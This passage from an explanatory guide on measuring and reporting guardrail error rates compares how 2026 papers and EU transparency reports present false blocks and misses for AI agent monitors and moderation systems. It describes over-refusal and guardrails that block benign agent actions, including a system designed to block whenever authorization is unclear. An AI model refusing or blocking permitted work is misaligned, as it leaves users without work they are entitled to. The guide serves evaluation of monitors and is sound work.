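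The results vary more when errors are concentrated in a few sessions, because some draws include those sessions several times and others leave them out. If a few users account for many of the sessions, the evaluator should resample users instead of sessions, since one user's sessions may all trigger the same false block.

Resampling can't produce errors that the original sample didn't contain. If the log has no labelled misses, every repetition gives an FNR of 0%, and the interval has zero width. The evaluator can then apply the rule of three to the number of independent sessions or users, which gives an upper bound on the share with at least one miss.

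## Reporting the rates in a guardrail evaluation

An evaluator who has the four counts can calculate any of the rates above. Readers of a published evaluation often get only two or three percentages, and what they can work out depends on which ones the evaluator chose. Guardrail evaluations from 2025 and 2026 follow several conventions:

| Reported figures | Denominators | What a reader can work out | What stays unknown |
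|---|---|---|---|
| FPR and FNR from separate datasets | Benign cases in one set, dangerous cases in another | The FDP at any assumed base rate | The base rate in real use |
| Approval rate on real traffic, with recall on test cases | All reviewed actions; dangerous test cases | The block rate, which limits how high the FPR can be | The FPR and the FDP |
| Precision, recall and F1 on a mixed benchmark | The classifier's blocks; dangerous cases | The FPR, if the evaluator gives the number of benign and dangerous cases | The FPR, if the evaluator doesn't |
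| False acceptance rate and false rejection rate | Dangerous attempts; benign attempts | The same as from FNR and FPR | The base rate in real use |
| Over-refusal rate | Benign prompts that look dangerous | The FPR on prompts of that kind | Misses, and the FPR on ordinary requests |
| Recall at a fixed FPR | Dangerous cases; the benign cases used to set the threshold | The FDP at any assumed base rate | Whether the FPR holds on new data |
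| Accuracy, or a similar combined score | All cases | The total share of errors | How many errors were false blocks |

Anthropic reports auto mode's FPR and FNR from separate datasets, while Trębacz and colleagues pair an approval rate with recall for Auto-review.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision covers false blocks and recall covers misses, but the two are not a complete report because precision depends on the benchmark's base rate, as explained earlier.

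*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail tested on 238 benign items and 369 violations. It blocked one benign item and missed six violations, for a precision of 99.73% and a recall of 98.37%. Its FPR was 1 / 238, or 0.42%, almost the same as in the running example. With a thousand benign actions for each dangerous one, its precision would be about 19%. That figure is uncertain because it depends on a single false block. The 95% interval for the FPR is 0.07% to 2.3%, which would put precision between 4% and 57%.

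Readers can check this because the paper prints the counts next to the rates. With only precision and recall, they would also need to know how many cases of each kind there were:

FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (dangerous cases / benign cases)

The same precision and recall would mean an FPR of 0.27% on a balanced benchmark and 2.4% on one with nine violations for each benign item.

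The F1 score is calculated from precision and recall, so it adds no information to them, and it ignores correct allows. On a test set with many violations, a guardrail can have a high F1 score and still block much of the safe content. A guardrail that blocked all 607 items in the COGNIT-Guard test would have an F1 score of 76%. One of the models tested scored only slightly higher, at 81%, while blocking 36% of the benign items. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that scores guard models separately on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, describes a high F1 score as a sign that a model blocks unsafe content while letting safe content pass. That description can be badly wrong for a set with many violations, but TRACE avoids the problem by also reporting the FPR and FNR.

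*TWGuard* (2026) adapts a guardrail to a local language. It reports the FPR alongside precision, recall and F1 because, in the developers' experience of running guardrails, false positives had made the product noticeably worse for users and raised maintenance costs.

Rates with the same name can count different units. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts whole trajectories. A safe trajectory with one or more interventions is one false positive, and an unsafe trajectory with an intervention at any point is a catch. As with the session rates earlier, both the FPR and recall will usually be higher than they would be per action.

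### False acceptances and false rejections

Researchers who study access control often use the false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR). For a guardrail classifier, accepting an action means allowing it, so the FAR is the FNR and the FRR is the FPR. This "FAR" measures misses, unlike the two weather-forecasting measures with the same abbreviation.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) reports the false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) of a system that learns normal tool calls from an agent's harmless runs and flags departures from them. The paper tests the system on two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary, and one that diagnoses computer faults. The system missed 2 of 20 misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 benign ones, so both rates were 10%. The 95% intervals are 3% to 30% for the FAR and 5% to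 19% for the FRR.

AgentGuardian also flagged six other benign runs in which the agent's language model had invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool. Abaev and colleagues count these separately as "benign execution failures" because, they argue, the model caused the problem and AgentGuardian was right to flag it. This is reasonable if the label applies to the agent's action, since nobody had asked for the invented file, but all six are false blocks if the label applies to the user's request.

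Adding the six benign execution failures to the eight false rejections would raise the FRR from 10% to 17.5% (14 of 80). Abaev and colleagues suggest that four of the eight false rejections, which had unusually long inputs or processing times, arguably belong with the execution failures instead. Moving those four would lower the FRR to 5%. When the researchers switched to a smaller language model, benign execution failures rose from 6 to 37, and the FRR alone would not show any of them.

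### A score that rewards blocking everything

Some evaluations combine both kinds of error in one number. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to turn a task into structured permissions, then checks each action against them with a mathematical solver. The paper's main measure, the "decision compliance rate", is (TP + TN) divided by all cases, which is the same as accuracy.

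ActPlane, one of the baselines Zhang and colleagues tested, blocked all 35 cases in a set of 20 unauthorized and 15 benign ones. Its compliance rate was 20 / 35, or 57.1%, although its false positive rate was 100%. The compliance rate of a system that blocks everything always equals the share of cases that are unauthorized. Zhang and colleagues caution that they ran ActPlane through an adapter on decisions outside its intended scope, so the result doesn't contradict its developers' own tests.

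The same check is useful for FAVA itself. The last column below gives the score for blocking every case:

| Benchmark | Dangerous | Benign | FAVA's false blocks | FAVA's score | Blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 201 | 16 | 15 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 303 | 56 | 54 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane Public | 20 | 15 | 0 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane traces | 114 | 76 | 0 | 100% | 60.0% |
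| All | 638 | 163 | 69 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On the two largest benchmarks, FAVA blocked 69 of 72 benign cases and did no better by this measure than a rule that blocks everything. Its advantage comes entirely from the two ActPlane sets, where it made no errors. On the larger set, it used trace evidence that the benchmark supplied, so Zhang and colleagues report that result separately.

Over all four benchmarks, FAVA's recall was 98.9% and its FPR was 42%. Zhang and colleagues disclose that it allowed only 57.7% of benign cases, and say they designed it to block whenever authorization was unclear. They also publish all four counts for every system they tested on each benchmark. The problem is using the combined score as the headline.

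### Benchmarks with only one kind of case

Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest and later OR-Bench made it standard to measure this over-refusal. The over-refusal rate is the number of safe prompts refused divided by the total number of safe prompts.

Guardrail evaluations still use XSTest's safe prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports the share of the 250 safe prompts that a probe (a small classifier attached to a language model) wrongly flags. This share is an FPR on prompts written to be confusing. It probably overstates the FPR on ordinary requests, so multiplying it by a day's traffic would be a mistake. With 250 prompts, the smallest rate above zero is 0.4% (one flagged prompt), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07%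 to 2.2%.

A test set with no dangerous cases can't measure misses, so a classifier that never blocked anything would get a perfect score. The FDP is also useless on such a set, because every block is a mistake.

The opposite problem occurs when a benchmark has no benign cases. *SafeClaw-R* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks the actions of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. On Google Workspace tasks (email, calendars and documents), the system wrongly blocked or held for review 7 of 205 benign cases (3.4%, with an interval of 1.7% to 6.9%). The mistakes included asking for confirmation before saving contacts to the user's own computer.

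The SafeClaw-R paper also tests the system on 49 malicious add-ons, known as skills. It reports "no observed false positives within the evaluated malicious set", but false positives were impossible because every skill in the set was malicious. The paper later explains this and says that future work should include benign skills. Without them, the results can't distinguish SafeClaw-R from a system that rejects every skill.

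Recall on the malicious skills depends on whether a third verdict, "review", which leaves the decision to the user, counts as a detection. The published table lists 131 verdicts, with a skill counted once for each kind of threat it contains. Of these, 54 were blocks, 76 were reviews and one was a pass. Recall is therefore 99.2% (130/131) if reviews count as detections, but 41% (54/131) if only blocks do. Counting each of the 49 skills once, with one miss, would give 98.0%. None of these equals the stated detection rate of 97.8%, so the denominator for that figure is unclear.

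Wang and colleagues treat reviews the same way for dangerous and benign actions, since a benign action held for review counts as a false positive. But their 95.2% accuracy on about 2,000 Workspace cases also counts confusing "block" with "review" as an error. Besides the seven false positives, there are roughly 89 wrong verdicts, and a reader can't tell from the accuracy how many of them let a dangerous action through.

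They report no errors in their third test, which used 2,020 pieces of code, half of them benign. All were variants of 20 original scripts with cosmetic changes such as unused variables. The effective sample size for estimating the FPR on new benign scripts is therefore closer to 10 than to 1,010. With no errors, the 95% upper bound on the FPR is about 26% for 10 independent scripts, compared with 0.3% for 1,010.

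### Recall at a fixed FPR

If a classifier produces a score, an evaluator can set the threshold to give a chosen FPR and then report recall. This makes classifiers easy to compare and gives readers both rates they need to calculate the FDP.

The benign cases used to set the threshold shouldn't be the only ones used to check it, because a threshold that produces few false alerts on one sample may produce more on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) handles this well. It sets the threshold using only legitimate replies and allows at most three false alerts, which keeps the FPR on those replies below 2%. It then freezes the threshold and counts false alerts among 192 other legitimate replies. Many of the test replies came from the same 24 request templates, so it calculates the interval by resampling whole templates, as in the cluster bootstrap described earlier.

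An FPR target that sounds low may still be too high for an agent. In the running example, an FPR of 2% would mean 2,000 false blocks. Even if the classifier caught all 100 dangerous actions, 95% of its blocks would be mistakes.

The FPR can also drift after the evaluator sets the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* examines probes whose threshold stays the same when developers update the underlying language model. It reports the measured FPR divided by the target FPR. A ratio of 1 means the probe is on target, and a ratio of 5 would mean that a threshold chosen to flag 1% of benign cases now flags 5%. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on a threshold, so it could stay the same even if the FPR rose this much. An evaluator should therefore report the version of the underlying model along with the FPR.

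### The European Union's reporting template

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated content moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the reporting template, which asks for accuracy, precision and recall. The instructions for these three fields don't specify formulas or a denominator. Services must report separate figures for each type of moderation system, and explain and justify each indicator in a column for contextual information.

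The instructions also call for all three figures "for automatically removed content". That makes sense for precision, but calculating recall requires a count of the harmful content that the system left up. Under a literal reading, accuracy would equal precision, and recall would always be 100%.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. These can both be correct if violations are so rare that missing nearly half of them still leaves accuracy at 100% after rounding.

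If a platform's three figures all describe the same content, they also reveal what share of that content broke the rules. Misses and false removals together make up all the errors, which gives:

share that violates = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The results for YouTube and TikTok are very different:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that violates |
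|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |

YouTube's figures are consistent with automated systems catching about one violation in 670 in a set of mostly harmless content. The systems' accuracy is almost exactly what they would have scored by removing nothing. Their 86% precision doesn't show this. As *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns, high precision doesn't mean that a system detected most of the actual risks.

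TikTok's figures almost certainly don't describe everything people upload, since that would mean 96% of uploads broke the rules. They might describe content that TikTok had already identified as suspicious, or the three figures might have different denominators. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the 93.8% as the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without prior human review. If so, the figure probably measures how TikTok divides work between software and people, and leaves out violations that neither found.

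TikTok and YouTube both filled in a field called "recall", but they almost certainly used different denominators, so the 600-fold difference between their figures does not mean that TikTok's systems catch violations 600 times as often.

The Act also requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country instead, and that Pinterest provided no breakdown. A common template makes the figures easier to collect, but they are comparable only if it also specifies what each denominator includes. This template covers content moderation, so it wouldn't define how to count a coding agent's commands.

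### A minimum report

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the counts and a short description of how they were made. Here is such a report for the running example, assuming that the evaluator labelled actions by whether the user had authorized them:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Four counts | 83 correct blocks, 17 misses, 400 false blocks, 99,600 correct allows |
| Labelling rule | An action is dangerous if the user had not authorized it |
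| Actions included | Every action the agent attempted; the classifier judged all of them |
| Unit | One attempted action, with each retry counted separately |
| Source of the data | Hypothetical counts, based on published error rates |
| Base rate | 100 of 100,100 actions (0.10%), an assumption |
| FPR | 400 / 100,000 = 0.40% (95% interval 0.36% to 0.44%) |
| FNR | 17 / 100 = 17% (11% to 26%) |
| FDP in these data | 400 / 483 = 83% (79% to 86%) |
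| FDP at other base rates | 32% at a base rate of 1%; 98% at 0.01% |

The intervals treat the actions as independent. An evaluator using real logs should report the number of sessions and users, and resample by session or by user, depending on which the errors cluster in.

If the benign and dangerous cases come from separate datasets, the report should give two pairs of counts, describe both sources, and replace the observed FDP with values calculated at several base rates.

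Some cases don't fit the four counts, such as when the classifier times out, returns an answer that the software can't read, or asks for human review. The evaluator should report how many such cases there were and whether and how they were counted, and do the same for actions with unclear labels. An evaluator who hasn't labelled any allowed actions should write "not measured" for the FNR, since a blank or a zero could look like a good result.

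A company that doesn't want to reveal how much traffic it handles can publish the counts from a random sample, which are all readers need to calculate the rates and their intervals.

If a table won't fit, two sentences can cover the essentials: "The classifier blocked 400 of 100,000 benign actions (0.4%) and missed 17 of 100 dangerous ones (17%). If one action in a thousand is dangerous, about five in six blocks will be mistakes." The labelling rule and the source of the data can go in a footnote.

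### Questions to ask about "0.4% false positives"

A product page or news story may offer nothing more than a phrase like this one. These questions show how much its meaning can vary:

- **What is it 0.4% of?** If it is a share of benign actions, the running example has 400 false blocks. If it is a share of blocks, 83 correct blocks would come with less than one false block on average.
- **Does the denominator include actions that the classifier never saw?** If nine out of ten benign actions skip the classifier, 0.4% of all benign actions is 4% of those it judges.
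- **Is the unit an action or a session?** If 0.4% of sessions contain a false block and each has 100 judged benign actions, the rate per action is only about 0.004%, assuming independent errors.
- **Who decided which blocks were mistakes, and by what rule?** In the earlier example of a classifier with a safety margin, the FPR was 0.2% or 3.6% depending on whether deliberate blocks of harmless requests counted.
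- **How many benign cases were there?** One false block in 250 cases and 400 in 100,000 are both 0.4%, but the first is compatible with a true rate above 2%.
- **Where did the benign cases come from?** A rate of 0.4% on prompts designed to look dangerous is much more impressive than 0.4% on routine file edits.
- **How many dangerous actions did the same version miss at the same settings?** A classifier can reach any FPR, including zero, by blocking less.
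- **How common are dangerous actions where you plan to use it?** The rarer they are, the larger the share of blocks that will be mistakes.
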